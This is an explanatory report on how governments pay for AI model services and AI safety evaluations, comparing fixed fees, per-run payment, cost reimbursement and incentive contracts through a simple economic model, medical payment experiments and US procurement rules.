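# How governments pay for AI safety evaluation and AI model services, and what each form of payment encourages

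## What governments buy from AI developers and evaluators, and how they can pay

Governments buy the use of artificial intelligence (AI) models for public work and tests of whether AI models are safe. How they pay affects the amount and quality of what they get. In October 2026 US federal agencies stopped paying a nominal flat fee for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and began paying by use, under an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government. Each question now adds to an agency's bill and OpenAI's revenue, which it did not do under the flat fee. The agencies and OpenAI therefore have a reason to care how many questions public employees ask and how long the answers are.

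### Model services and safety evaluations

A developer is a company that trains AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A model service is the use of a developer's model by public employees or public systems. The supplier, whoever is paid under the contract, is often a different company. For example, GSA's price list, *Buy SI*, lists a reseller as the point of contact for Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok.

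When a government buys a poor AI model, much of the harm falls on people other than the officials who use it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, covers 13 purchases in depth, including software that helps assess veterans' benefit claims, a system that compares faces at airports, and one that maps disaster damage from aerial images. Officials at the disaster agency noticed that the damage model struggled to tell types of dwelling apart. When such a system misreads a photograph, the homeowner suffers the consequences. The agency has since retired the model.

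A safety evaluation tests a model, or a developer's practices, for dangerous abilities, failures or weak safeguards. The evaluator may be a public body, a nonprofit or a company. Officials use the results to judge what a model can do, and developers use them to fix flaws before release. A poor evaluation can lead to harm even for people who have never used the model, such as patients at a hospital whose network an attacker breaks into with the model's help.

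A government can get safety evaluations in several ways, and it can combine them. It can buy them. The Army's Project Linchpin, one of the cases GAO reviewed, includes a contract for test and evaluation services. It can also employ people to do the testing. In the United States, a division of the Commerce Department does this work. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives its current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It began as the AI Safety Institute and was called CAISI until autumn 2026.

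The third way is to accept free access to models. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let its staff test models before public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers frequently gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The announcement doesn't mention either side paying the other. OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar agreements, so all five major US developers now take part. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the arrangement as voluntary, so developers can stop providing access. The centre also still has to pay its staff.

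### Hidden quality

The form of payment matters because suppliers' interests differ from the government's, and the government sees only part of their work. A company has to earn more than it spends, whatever else it cares about. If officials could see everything a supplier did, the form of payment would matter little, because they could write the work they wanted into the contract and refuse to pay for anything less.

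The part of a purchase that a government can see is usually a count. For model services, developers measure and bill use in tokens, which are chunks of text, each roughly a short word. The count normally includes both what the user sends and what the model writes, and often the reasoning the model produces before it answers. An agency can read the total on its bill, but it has a much harder time telling whether a 3,000-token answer was any better than a 500-token answer would have been.

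The natural unit in safety evaluation is the evaluation run, which is one attempt by a model at one test task. Evaluators repeat runs because a model may fail at a task nine times and succeed on the tenth. If a model can carry out a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, evaluators have about an 82% chance of missing the ability in ten runs (0.98¹⁰) and about a 13% chance in a hundred (0.98¹⁰⁰). A contract can specify the number of runs.

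But the 2% success rate depends partly on the evaluator's skill. With better instructions and tools, the same model might succeed in 20% of attempts, and then ten runs would miss the ability only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). In this example, ten skilled runs are slightly more likely to find the ability than a hundred careless ones. The buyer can count the runs, but it cannot easily judge the skill unless it employs people who could have done the testing themselves. The evaluator's skill is therefore a form of hidden quality, which means quality that the buyer cannot observe well enough to write into the contract.

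Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed said they had trouble working out how to test AI systems before and after purchase, found the prices hard to understand, and did not have enough technical experts. Officials at NIST, the standards institute within the Commerce Department, told GAO that well-defined, universal tests of AI do not yet exist because the services are so varied and complex. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a team buying software for benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing between bidders. GAO picked its cases for variety, so they do not show how common these problems are across the government.

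Some of this quality is hidden only because the contract does not define it. The Defense Department first funded Maven, a system that picks out possible targets in satellite and aerial imagery, without well-defined requirements so that it could get the system quickly. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and they have since been adding performance measures to the follow-on contracts. Better drafting can solve this kind of problem, but it helps much less when the buyer cannot tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

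Governments have more trouble judging the quality of safety evaluations than of model services. An employee who gets a useless draft from a chatbot will often notice and complain. But a test report that finds no problems looks the same whether the model is safe or the test was weak, and the mistake may come to light only after someone has misused the model, if at all. Outsiders cannot check the US government's own testing either, because CAISSI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

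### Four forms of payment

An agency that wants a new model tested could pay an evaluator in four ways. A fixed fee is a sum that the parties set in advance and that does not change with the amount supplied, such as $500,000 for a report, however much work the report takes. Per-unit payment might be $100 for each evaluation run, so 5,000 runs would also cost $500,000. Cost reimbursement covers the evaluator's allowable costs, mainly salaries and computing, plus an agreed fee of perhaps $40,000. Payment for results makes part of the money depend on a measured outcome, such as whether a second evaluator later finds serious flaws that the first one missed.

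All four might cost the agency the same in the end, but they differ in how the supplier's profit changes when the supplier does a little more work.

| Form of payment | Effect of one more unit of work on the supplier's profit | Nearest US contract type |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | Profit falls by the cost of the work | Firm-fixed-price contract |
| Per-unit payment | Profit rises if the price exceeds the cost | Fixed unit prices under an indefinite-quantity contract; time-and-materials contract |
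| Cost reimbursement | Profit stays the same, because the buyer covers the cost and the fee does not move | Cost-plus-fixed-fee contract |
| Payment for results | Profit rises only if the measured result improves by enough to cover the cost | Incentive contract |

Salaries for public testers belong in the same category as cost reimbursement because the government covers the cost of the work, and the testers' pay does not depend directly on how many runs they complete or what they find.

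### The legal names

US agencies buy most things under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which the Trump administration has been rewriting under the name *FAR Overhaul*. Part 16 of the new text covers contract types. Fixed-price contracts are the default, and under a firm-fixed-price contract the price stays the same whatever the work costs the contractor. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026), an agency agrees to pay $100 million for new cybersecurity software. The contractor keeps $10 million if it builds the software for $90 million, and bears the loss if it spends more than $100 million.

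"Fixed price" in this legal sense is broader than a fixed fee. Agencies order ChatGPT through GSA's schedule of pre-negotiated indefinite-quantity contracts, which set prices but leave the amount open. A contract can therefore fix the price per token while leaving the total bill to depend on use. Someone who knows only that an agency has a fixed-price contract for AI can't tell whether the supplier gains or loses when public employees use the model more.

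Time-and-materials contracts are a form of per-unit payment in which the unit is an hour of labour. The buyer pays a set hourly rate, which includes profit, plus the actual cost of materials. The regulation requires the government to monitor the work because such a contract gives the contractor no positive profit incentive to control costs or use labour efficiently.

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the buyer pays allowable costs up to a ceiling. Agencies may use one only when they cannot define the work, or estimate its cost, well enough to fix a price, and they may not use one for commercial products and services. They therefore cannot use one for an ordinary chatbot subscription, but could still use one for custom development or research on new tests. A fee set as a percentage of actual costs is illegal because it would reward waste. With a 10% fee, a contractor would earn ten cents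 more profit for every extra dollar it spent.

One variant, the firm-fixed-price, level-of-effort contract, suits evaluation work particularly well. It pays a set sum for a set amount of effort on an investigation whose details nobody can specify in advance. The product is usually a report, but payment depends on the effort, not on what the report contains. The supplier cannot raise its profit by working fewer hours than it promised, as it could under an ordinary fixed fee, so despite the contract's name, its incentives are closer to those of a salary.

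The administration apparently takes a similar view. An executive order of April 2026 requires agency heads to approve a written justification for any large contract that is not fixed-price, and for any large level-of-effort contract. The threshold is $100 million at the Defense Department and $10 million at most civilian agencies. Research and development contracts are exempt, so a good deal of evaluation work may be too.

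Incentive contracts come closest to payment for results. They start from a fixed price or reimbursed costs, then raise or lower the supplier's profit depending on cost, performance or delivery. Usually only part of the payment depends on these measures. When nobody can set an objective target in advance, a board of officials can judge the work afterwards and recommend an award fee.

Some agencies can also sign agreements that the regulation doesn't cover. The Defense Department uses these "other transaction" agreements for research and prototypes, and they leave the parties much freer to choose their terms. The department signed four of them with leading AI companies in July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The parties can write any of the four forms of payment into such an agreement, so it isn't a fifth form. GAO has warned that these agreements risk less accountability and transparency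 than ordinary contracts.

Other governments use the same forms under different names. In British defence purchasing, a "firm price" is what Americans call firm-fixed-price, while a "fixed price" can change with an agreed index. British officials also use the term "payment by results", and they refer to "call-offs" from a framework agreement where Americans refer to orders under an indefinite-quantity contract. The European Commission calls time and materials "time and means". It can pay grants as lump sums, unit costs or reimbursement of actual costs, which closely match three of the four forms.

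### The size of the market

Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* counts 1,743 US federal AI contracts up to March 2026. Agencies had obligated, or formally committed, $7.2 billion. The contracts' potential value, if agencies used every option and placed every order, was $91.8 billion. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by the same researchers (Dawson, Denford and Desouza), puts the figures two years earlier at $675 million and $4.6 billion. The growth is very fast, but from a small base, and $7.2 billion is less than 1% of total federal contract spending in a single year.

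The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the potential value. The largest sums that *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) lists for civilian departments are $197 million at Commerce and $138 million at Health and Human Services. The biggest vendors include Palantir, MITRE and Booz Allen Hamilton, which build systems and advise agencies but are not leading model developers. Firm-fixed-price contracts are increasing, but most of the potential value is still in contracts whose total depends on later orders or on the supplier's costs.

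The count includes only contracts whose descriptions mention AI. It can easily miss a purchase like the one GSA once made of software for tracking building maintenance, which came with a chatbot the agency had not asked for. A deal at a dollar per agency adds almost nothing to a total measured in dollars, however many people use the service. Much of the government's safety evaluation would not appear at all, because CAISI pays its testers salaries and developers provide their models without a contract price.

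## Over-provision and under-provision: a simple model and the experiments that test it

Each extra test run costs money and usually adds less than the one before. The right number of runs is reached when one more would be worth just what it costs. Over-provision means going past that point, so that the last runs cost more than they are worth to the public. Under-provision means stopping before it, leaving out runs that would have been worth more than they cost.

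### How many runs are right

Suppose an AI model has a dangerous failure that appears in 1% of runs. If the evaluator finds it, the developer can fix it before release. If the evaluator misses it, the public suffers $1 million of harm. Each run costs $100, and the evaluator must choose the number of runs before seeing any results.

The chance that n runs all miss the failure is 0.99ⁿ. If they do, one more run has a 1% chance of catching it and saving $1 million, which is worth $10,000 on average. Before any runs are done, the expected value of run n + 1 is therefore $10,000 × 0.99ⁿ. The first run is worth $10,000 and the 101st about $3,660. The 459th is worth $100.21, just over its cost, and the 460th is worth $99.21, just under it, so the best number of runs is 459.

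They still leave a 1% chance of a miss, because reducing it further would cost more than it saved. The right number rises more slowly than the harm a miss would do. If that harm were ten times as large, at $10 million, the right number would be 688, only about 50% higher.

### What the supplier chooses

Ellis and McGuire (1986), in *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement*, worked out how payment moves a supplier, in this case a hospital, away from the right quantity. In 1983 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying hospitals a set amount per case, depending on the diagnosis, instead of repaying their costs. In their model, a doctor who cares about both the hospital's profit and the patient's benefit decides how much treatment to give.

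For AI testing, the evaluator takes the doctor's place and the public takes the patient's. The evaluator chooses the number of runs, n, that makes this sum as large as possible:

F + rn − cn + αB(n)

F is the fixed fee, r the payment per run, c the cost per run, and B(n) the public benefit of n runs. α is how much the evaluator values a dollar of public benefit compared with a dollar of its own profit. Ellis and McGuire call a supplier that values them equally (α = 1) a perfect agent. They thought most doctors would have an α between 0 and 1.

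The evaluator adds a run whenever the payment for it, plus α times its value to the public, is at least its cost. The fixed fee is not part of that comparison, so raising it may lead an evaluator to take the job but does not increase the number of runs.

An evaluator with α = 0.1 that receives only a fixed fee bears the $100 cost of each run but counts only a tenth of the public benefit. It stops after 230 runs, when another run is worth about $1,000 to the public. If it is instead paid $120 per run, it earns $20 on every run and has no reason to stop before any ceiling the contract sets.

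Ellis and McGuire's solution combines a fixed fee with a payment per unit that is below cost. At $90 per run, the evaluator loses $10 on each one. It keeps going as long as a tenth of a run's public benefit is worth at least $10, so it stops at the right point, when the whole benefit falls below the run's $100 cost. The general formula for the payment per run is r = (1 − α)c, and the fixed fee has to cover the loss, here $4,590 over 459 runs.

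| Form of payment (α = 0.1) | Runs | Chance of a miss | Cost of runs plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee only | 230 | 9.9% | $122,100 |
| $120 per run, with a ceiling of 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 0.004% | $100,000 |
| Fixed fee plus $90 per run | 459 | 1.0% | $55,800 |

The last column leaves out the evaluator's profit because it is only a transfer from the buyer. In this example the fixed fee does more damage than the generous price per run only because the ceiling is fairly low. With a ceiling of 5,000 runs, the total under the per-run price would be $500,000.

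In Ellis and McGuire's own version, the buyer repays a share of the supplier's costs instead of setting a price, and the best share is 1 − α, or 90% here. Both methods pay the same amount until costs change. If computing became cheaper and a run cost $85, the evaluator would make $5 on each run at a price of $90, instead of losing $10, and would do as many runs as the ceiling allows. With a 90% share, the buyer would pay $76.50, and the evaluator would still lose $8.50 on each run. However, the buyer would have to audit the evaluator's costs to repay a share of them, which it can avoid by paying a set price.

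### Salaries and effort

A tester on a salary earns the same however many runs she does. If her employer also pays for the computing, she supplies only her own effort, so the number of runs she does depends on how much effort each one takes.

Suppose again that α is 0.1 and a run costs $100 in all. If $90 of that is computing and $10 is the tester's effort, she does 459 runs, the same as under the mixed payment. If effort accounts for $50, she stops at 299 runs and has a 5% chance of missing the failure. If it accounts for only $1, she does 688 runs, some of which aren't worth what they cost. A salary gives the right number of runs only when effort's share of the total cost happens to equal α.

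Some kinds of testing take much more effort than others. A tester can start a thousand runs of an existing test with one command, but building a new test may take her weeks. If she is paid a salary, she may therefore do too much automated work and too little laborious work, even if she cares equally about both.

### Where the assumptions are weak

Nobody knows an evaluator's α, and it probably differs between organisations and between people within them. The mixed payment still works fairly well if the buyer misjudges it. Suppose the buyer pays a fixed fee plus $90 per run because it believes α is 0.1, but the true figure is 0.05. The evaluator then does 390 runs and has a 2% chance of a miss. On a fixed fee alone, it would do 161 runs and have a 20% chance of a miss. If the true figure is 0.2, the evaluator does 528 runs under the mixed payment, which is somewhat too many. But if α is zero,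 the evaluator does no runs under either payment unless the contract requires some.

Ellis and McGuire suggested estimating α by comparing how strongly suppliers respond to payment with how strongly well-informed patients would respond to the price if they paid for treatment themselves. The patients' response is already hard to estimate in medicine. For safety evaluations, the equivalent figure would be mostly guesswork, because there is no market in which the people at risk buy test runs for themselves.

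The form of payment may also change α over time. Ellis and McGuire expected hospitals on fixed payments to compete for doctors who put less weight on patients' benefit, because those doctors would cost them less. An evaluation company on a fixed fee has a similar reason to prefer staff who stop testing early.

The example also assumes that runs are independent, each with a 1% chance of showing the failure, but real runs share instructions, tools and test design. If there is a 5% chance that the evaluator's method cannot trigger the failure at all, the chance of a miss never falls below 5%, however many runs the buyer pays for. The right number of runs hardly changes, at 454, but the chance of a miss after those runs is 6% instead of 1%. Beyond that point, spending on a second method would do more good than spending on more runs.

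Finally, the theory treats every run as equally useful. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on even the longest tasks in one of its sets of hacking tests. Repeating those tasks would reveal little more about what such models can do. Yet an evaluator paid per run earns as much from running an old, easy task as a new, hard one, and the easy run usually costs less. Ellis and McGuire pointed out that hospitals paid a fixed amount per case are similarly tempted to admit patients with mild illnesses and avoid those likely to need a lot of care.

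### How long each run should last

An evaluator also chooses how long a run may last, usually by limiting the number of tokens the model can use. A run that reaches the limit counts as a failure, even if the model would have succeeded a little later.

This limit strongly affects measured ability. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 report on work with the security company Irregular, describes hacking tests with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Returns therefore diminish here too, since each equal gain takes twice as many additional tokens as the last.

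The runs themselves cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 per model, which is small compared with the harm a model could do if testing missed one of its abilities. The total grows with the number of models and tasks, and harder tasks need longer runs.

Low limits also make models look less capable by cutting off the hardest tasks first. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published later in 2026, the tasks that would take a skilled person longest also needed the most tokens. AISI estimated the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model could complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. No model used fewer than 30 million tokens to finish a simulated attack on a company network, which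 would take an expert about 20 hours.

An evaluator that pays for computing out of a fixed fee therefore saves money by setting a low limit, and its report will make the model look safer than it is. A buyer can guard against this by asking for results at several limits. If the success rate is still rising at the highest limit, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

But longer runs are not always worth paying for. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five public benchmarks, with ten attempts per task. They let the models submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the attempts told them whether each answer was correct.

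| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

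The gains on the first two varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. Still, they contrast clearly with HealthBench, where raising the token limit more than 600-fold barely improved scores. In AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models analysed were still improving at 50 million tokens. Setting one limit for every test would therefore provide too many tokens for medical tests and too few for hacking tests.

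McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with several short ones using the same total number of tokens. Short attempts did relatively well on question-and-answer benchmarks and worst on tasks where the model had to keep working in the same software environment. If a contract measures work only by the number of runs, the evaluator can do many short runs, even on tasks where short runs reveal the least.

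Irregular has proposed choosing the limit at which the cost per success is lowest. Very short runs rarely succeed, and very long ones waste money on attempts that have already gone wrong, so the lowest cost is usually somewhere in between. That figure helps estimate what an attack would cost an attacker, but it does not give the right amount of testing because it leaves out the harm that a missed ability would cause. If that harm is large enough, testing well past this limit is worthwhile. AISI's plan is closer to the economic definition. It is trying to find the smallest budget beyond which more computing no longer lets a model complete harder tasks.

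### When the user chooses the quantity

Changing how a supplier is paid has less effect when someone else decides how much is supplied. Evaluators decide how much safety evaluation to do, whereas public employees decide how many questions to ask a model service, although the developer influences how long the answers are.

Suppose that an employee's most useful question each week is worth $1 to the public, that each further question is worth one cent less, and that answering any of them costs 20 cents. The public then benefits most if she asks about 80 questions a week. If she pays nothing, she may ask about 100, and the last 20 cost $4 to answer but are worth only about $2. She will probably stop somewhat earlier, because writing questions and reading the answers takes time.

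Agencies paid a flat fee for ChatGPT until October 2026 and now pay by use. The employee pays nothing under either arrangement, but OpenAI bore the cost of her extra questions under the flat fee, and the agency bears it now. The agency therefore has a reason to set quotas or give each department a budget. But if the price is above cost, it may restrict use too much. At 40 cents a question, the agency would want her to stop at about 60 questions, although the next 20 would be worth more than they cost to answer.

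*Supply-side and demand-side cost sharing in health care* (Ellis and McGuire, 1993) compares charging the patient with changing the incentives of the doctor or hospital. Ellis and McGuire's 1986 article gave reasons to prefer changing the provider's incentives for hospital care. A hospital with hundreds of patients can bear the risk of an expensive case more easily than one patient can, and the doctor usually decides on the treatment anyway. The second reason applies well to safety evaluations, where the evaluator makes the decisions, but less well to model services, where the employee decides whether to ask the model anything.

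Charging the user can also do harm. In the RAND health insurance experiment, which gave American families different insurance plans, people who had to pay part of the bill used less of every type of care. Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011), in *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour*, note that this barely harmed the average person's health but did harm people who were both poor and sick. A quota on AI questions could likewise save money on average but hurt the few employees who rely on the service most, though this is an inference from medicine.

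### Laboratory experiments in medicine

Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues tested the theory with 42 medical students in Bonn, who acted as doctors. They randomly assigned 20 students to earn a fee for each service and 22 to earn a fixed sum for each patient, which health economists call capitation. Each student saw 15 imaginary patients and chose between 0 and 10 units of treatment for each. The screen showed how every choice would affect the student's profit and the patient's benefit. The researchers converted the patients' benefit into money and gave it to a charity that pays for eye operations, so a selfish choice left less money for real patients.

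The best treatment for the patients averaged 5 units. Students paid by fees gave 6.60 and students paid by capitation gave 4.40, a third less. The effect of the payment method depended on how much treatment the patient needed.

| Units that were best for the patient | Average under fee for service | Average under capitation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.96 | 3.11 |
| 5 | 6.68 | 4.55 |
| 7 | 7.16 | 5.54 |

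Fee-for-service payment led to the most over-treatment of patients who needed little care, and capitation, a fixed payment per patient, led to the most under-treatment of patients who needed a lot. If the same holds for AI testing, a fixed fee will lead to the most under-testing of models that need unusually thorough testing, and a price per run will lead to the most unnecessary testing of simple models.

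The students were far from purely selfish, which in the theory's terms means α was well above zero. Under capitation they would have earned the most by giving no treatment, but across both groups only 8% of choices maximised the student's profit. Patients lost about 10% of their possible benefit under fees and 13% under capitation.

However, the benchmark in this experiment is the treatment that is best for the patient regardless of cost, while the right quantity in the theory takes cost into account. A student who gave slightly less than the benchmark may have stopped where further treatment was no longer worth its cost, which a good payment system should encourage. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence of over-provision under fees than of under-provision under capitation.

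Another laboratory experiment, *Custom-made healthcare*, had the same participants treat patients under both forms of payment. They gave considerably more care to fee-for-service patients than to capitation patients with the same illness and preferences. When the experimenters cut the capitation payment, the participants did not reduce treatment. This fits the prediction that the size of a fixed fee does not affect how much a supplier does once it has accepted the work.

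Neither experiment included a salary, and participants in both chose a quantity without doing any work. *Payment Systems in the Healthcare Industry* (Green 2013, published in a journal in 2014) used a real task. Participants corrected spelling mistakes for other people, and the forms of payment included fees, capitation and a salary. They did the most work under fees, and about the same amount under salary as under capitation. But the number of correct edits did not differ between the three, so the extra work under fees did not improve quality. Green concluded that people in this role want to do good work anyway, and that relying only on financial incentives makes care worse and more expensive.

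Lagarde and Blaauw (2017), in *Physicians' responses to financial and social incentives*, used a task closer to medicine. They asked 132 South African medical students to type the results of blood tests into a computer. Each student worked for three eight-minute periods, each under a different form of payment, in random order. The salary was 125 rand per period, the fee was 1 rand per entry, and capitation paid 15 or 20 rand per patient report, depending on its length. None of the three payments depended on accuracy. For a randomly chosen half of the students, each correct entry also earned half a rand for a health charity.

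| Form of payment | Entries, no charity | Correct entries, no charity | Entries, with charity | Correct entries, with charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per entry | 200 | 65 | 180 | 94 |
| Capitation | 188 | 78 | 172 | 105 |
| Salary | 148 | 101 | 145 | 118 |

Without the charity, students on a salary typed about a quarter less than students on fees but made over 50% more correct entries, a count that excludes unnecessary entries. Each correct entry cost about 3 rand under fees and 1.24 rand under the salary. A buyer who looked only at the total number of entries would have thought that students on fees did the most work.

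An earlier version of the experiment, *Testing the effects of remuneration schemes and social benefits on doctors' effort* (Lagarde and Blaauw, 2014), also measured unnecessary work. On every second report, four results were already in the system, and the instructions told students that they need not type them again. Under fees, students still earned a rand for each one they retyped, and they retyped more than under salary or capitation. This resembles an evaluator repeating tests whose results are already known.

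Lagarde and Blaauw divided the students without the charity payment into two groups by how many correct entries they made under fees. The better half worked much the same under every form of payment. The other half typed 96 fewer entries under the salary but got 70 more right. Some of this contrast may be due to chance, because students who had a bad period under fees would probably have improved in another period anyway. Still, it suggests that the form of payment matters most for suppliers who care least about quality, as the theory predicts.

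The good results for salaries may not hold as well for testers in permanent jobs, who have many other ways to spend the day. A student in a computer room for eight minutes has little else to do, so the temptation to slack is weak.

### Evidence from clinics

Evidence from real clinics is less precise. Ellis and McGuire cite a study of one Seattle health plan that received a fixed sum per member. Its hospital admission rate was about 40% lower than under fee-for-service care with full insurance, and total spending was about 25% lower. The study shows that organisations respond strongly to how they are paid, but not whether the patients who stayed out of hospital needed to be admitted.

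Cochrane's *Payment methods for healthcare providers in outpatient healthcare settings* (2021) reviews 27 studies published by March 2019, 12 of them randomised trials. Most of the studies concerned family doctors in rich countries. Raising the fee for a service probably increased child immunisation rates by about 25%. Adding fees to another form of payment may have increased the number of services provided by 37%, but Cochrane has low confidence in that figure.

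The evidence is weakest on the comparison that matters most here, between fees and salaries or capitation. Cochrane could not say with any confidence whether doctors paid by fee provide more than doctors paid the other two ways, and none of the studies that compared them measured quality. In one randomised trial, doctors on fees saw more patients who were well than salaried doctors did, which suggests unnecessary visits. The clearest findings about salaries and quality therefore come from computer-based experiments with students.

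In field studies, it is also hard to separate how payment changes people's behaviour from how it changes who does the work. Cadena and Smith (2021), in *Performance Pay, Productivity, and Strategic Opt-Out*, studied an American health centre that moved its staff from salaries to payment per visit. Those on the new plan saw 18% more patients, but only a small part of the increase came from individuals working differently. The rest came from changes in who worked there and from staff choosing when to switch. If a government changes how it pays evaluators, most of the effect may likewise come from changes in which organisations bid for the work.

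### How far medicine resembles AI testing

In both medicine and AI testing, an expert chooses how much to do, the buyer cannot easily judge whether it was enough, and much of the benefit goes to someone who is neither buyer nor seller. The experiments suggest that payment influences what experts in this position do but does not fully determine it. The same is probably true of AI evaluators, though the size of the effects may differ.

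Under-provision could be worse in AI testing than in hospitals. Ellis and McGuire expected lawsuits, professional habits and patients' expectations to limit how far hospitals would cut care. A patient who leaves hospital too early may come back or complain, but the people put at risk by a superficial safety evaluation don't usually know that it took place. AI evaluation is also a young profession with few settled standards, so evaluators have fewer professional habits to keep them from doing too little.

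Over-provision could be more extreme too, because an evaluator can add work more easily. An evaluator can start 10,000 test runs overnight, whereas a doctor paid by fee can see only so many patients in a day, and the students in Bonn could choose no more than 10 units. Too much medical treatment also harms patients, so a doctor who cares about them has a reason to stop. Extra test runs mostly waste money and computing, so even a conscientious evaluator has little reason to stop if each run is profitable.

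## Fixed fees: cost control, thin service and prices below cost

Three arrangements in this market are called fixed fees. A government may pay a set price for a defined deliverable, such as a report on a model's hacking ability. It may pay a flat price for unlimited access to a model service. Or it may pay a nominal price, such as a dollar a year, that is far below the cost of the service.

When a buyer pays a fixed fee for a deliverable, the supplier decides how much work to do and keeps whatever it doesn't spend. In the earlier example, an evaluator paid this way stopped at 230 test runs although 459 were worth doing. The missing work lowers the quality of the report, but this is hard to notice because the buyer receives one report either way.

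Under a flat price for access, employees choose how much to use the service and the supplier bears the cost. The employee in the earlier example would ask up to 100 questions a week if they were free, though only about 80 are worth the 20 cents each one costs to answer. A limit of 80 would suit both the public and the supplier. But the supplier would save another 20 cents for every question it cut below 80. With a limit of 40, it would save a further $8 a week, and the public would lose answers worth about $16.

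A nominal price gives employees and agencies just as little reason to economise. The supplier, however, loses money from the start and hopes to earn it back from later sales, so until then it has a strong reason to provide a service that people like. Quality may suffer later if agencies find it hard to leave.

### The administration's case for fixed prices

Executive Order 14402, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), makes fixed prices the default for US federal purchases. The administration argues that contractors have little reason to hold down costs the government will repay, and that officials can describe the work vaguely under such contracts. Under a fixed price, it argues, a contractor makes more profit by controlling its costs and delivering quickly. The order cites about $120 billion that agencies committed to cost-reimbursement consulting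 contracts in fiscal year 2024.

The argument applies to some parts of AI testing. If an evaluator on a fixed fee finds a way to run the same tests with $50,000 less computing, it keeps the $50,000, so it has a reason to look for such savings. If the government reimburses its costs instead, the government keeps the savings and the evaluator gains nothing from looking. Fixed prices can also benefit the government, because evaluators that have learned to work more cheaply can bid less for the next contract.

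Under the order, contracting officers must justify in writing any contract that is not fixed-price. The agency head must also approve such contracts above $100 million at the Defense Department, $35 million at NASA, $25 million at Homeland Security and $10 million at most civilian agencies. Agency heads may delegate this approval only to non-career employees, which in practice means political appointees. The order also gave each agency 90 days to review its ten largest contracts that are not fixed-price and try to move them toward fixed prices. Agencies must report their exceptions to the White House budget office twice a year.

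Emergency work and research and development are exempt from the approval and renegotiation rules, but still need a written justification. Safety evaluation may not count as research. The exemption covers "research and development or pre-production development for major systems acquisition", and a strict reader could take "for major systems acquisition" to limit research and development as well as pre-production development. The order's opening section mentions research separately, which favours the broader reading. Subject to Inquiry, a law firm's blog, also warns that the exemption's scope is open to interpretation.

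The thresholds probably matter less than the paperwork for most evaluation contracts. Each of the European and British contracts described below would fall under the $10 million limit, but an official would still have to write a justification for repaying an evaluator's costs, which a fixed price would not require.

The fixed-price default also accepts contracts that tie profit to measures of performance. *President Trump's EO Makes Fixed-Price Contracts the Default Procurement Method* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that these could include some cost-reimbursement contracts with an award fee. Time-and-materials contracts do not meet the first part of the definition, although their hourly rates are fixed. A contract with a set price per token probably meets that part.

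Wiley mainly objects that forcing a fixed price onto uncertain work can raise the cost. Suppose an evaluation has an 80% chance of costing $400,000 and a 20% chance of costing $900,000, because early tests may turn up something that needs a long investigation. The average cost is $500,000, so no evaluator can afford to bid much less. A cautious one will add something for the risk, and a small nonprofit that could not survive losing $400,000 on a $500,000 bid may not bid at all.

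Fixed fees create a further problem for safety tests, which often cost more when the evaluator has found signs of danger. The evaluator must then pay for every extra hour itself, just when the public most needs the work to continue.

### What a supplier cuts when it keeps the savings

The order recommends fixed prices for "a well-defined outcome", but the thoroughness of a report is hard to define. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines contracts that cannot define everything the buyer cares about. It compares a private contractor with a public employee, using prisons as the main example. The contractor receives a set price and keeps any savings, so the argument also applies to fixed fees.

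A government can't plan for everything that might happen, so its contract with a supplier is incomplete, and the supplier can change how it works without breaking the contract. A private prison might hire cheaper guards, for example, and an evaluator might assign less experienced testers.

In Hart and colleagues' model, the supplier can put effort e into cutting costs or effort i into improving quality. Cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by an amount worth b(e). Improving quality adds β(i) to the value of the service, after deducting what the improvement costs to run.

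Hart and colleagues' other main premise is that a contractor can cut costs without asking anyone, but has to negotiate with the government to be paid for an improvement. The model assumes that the two split the gain equally. A government employee needs permission for both kinds of change, and she receives half of only the share of the gain, called λ, that the government could not get without her.

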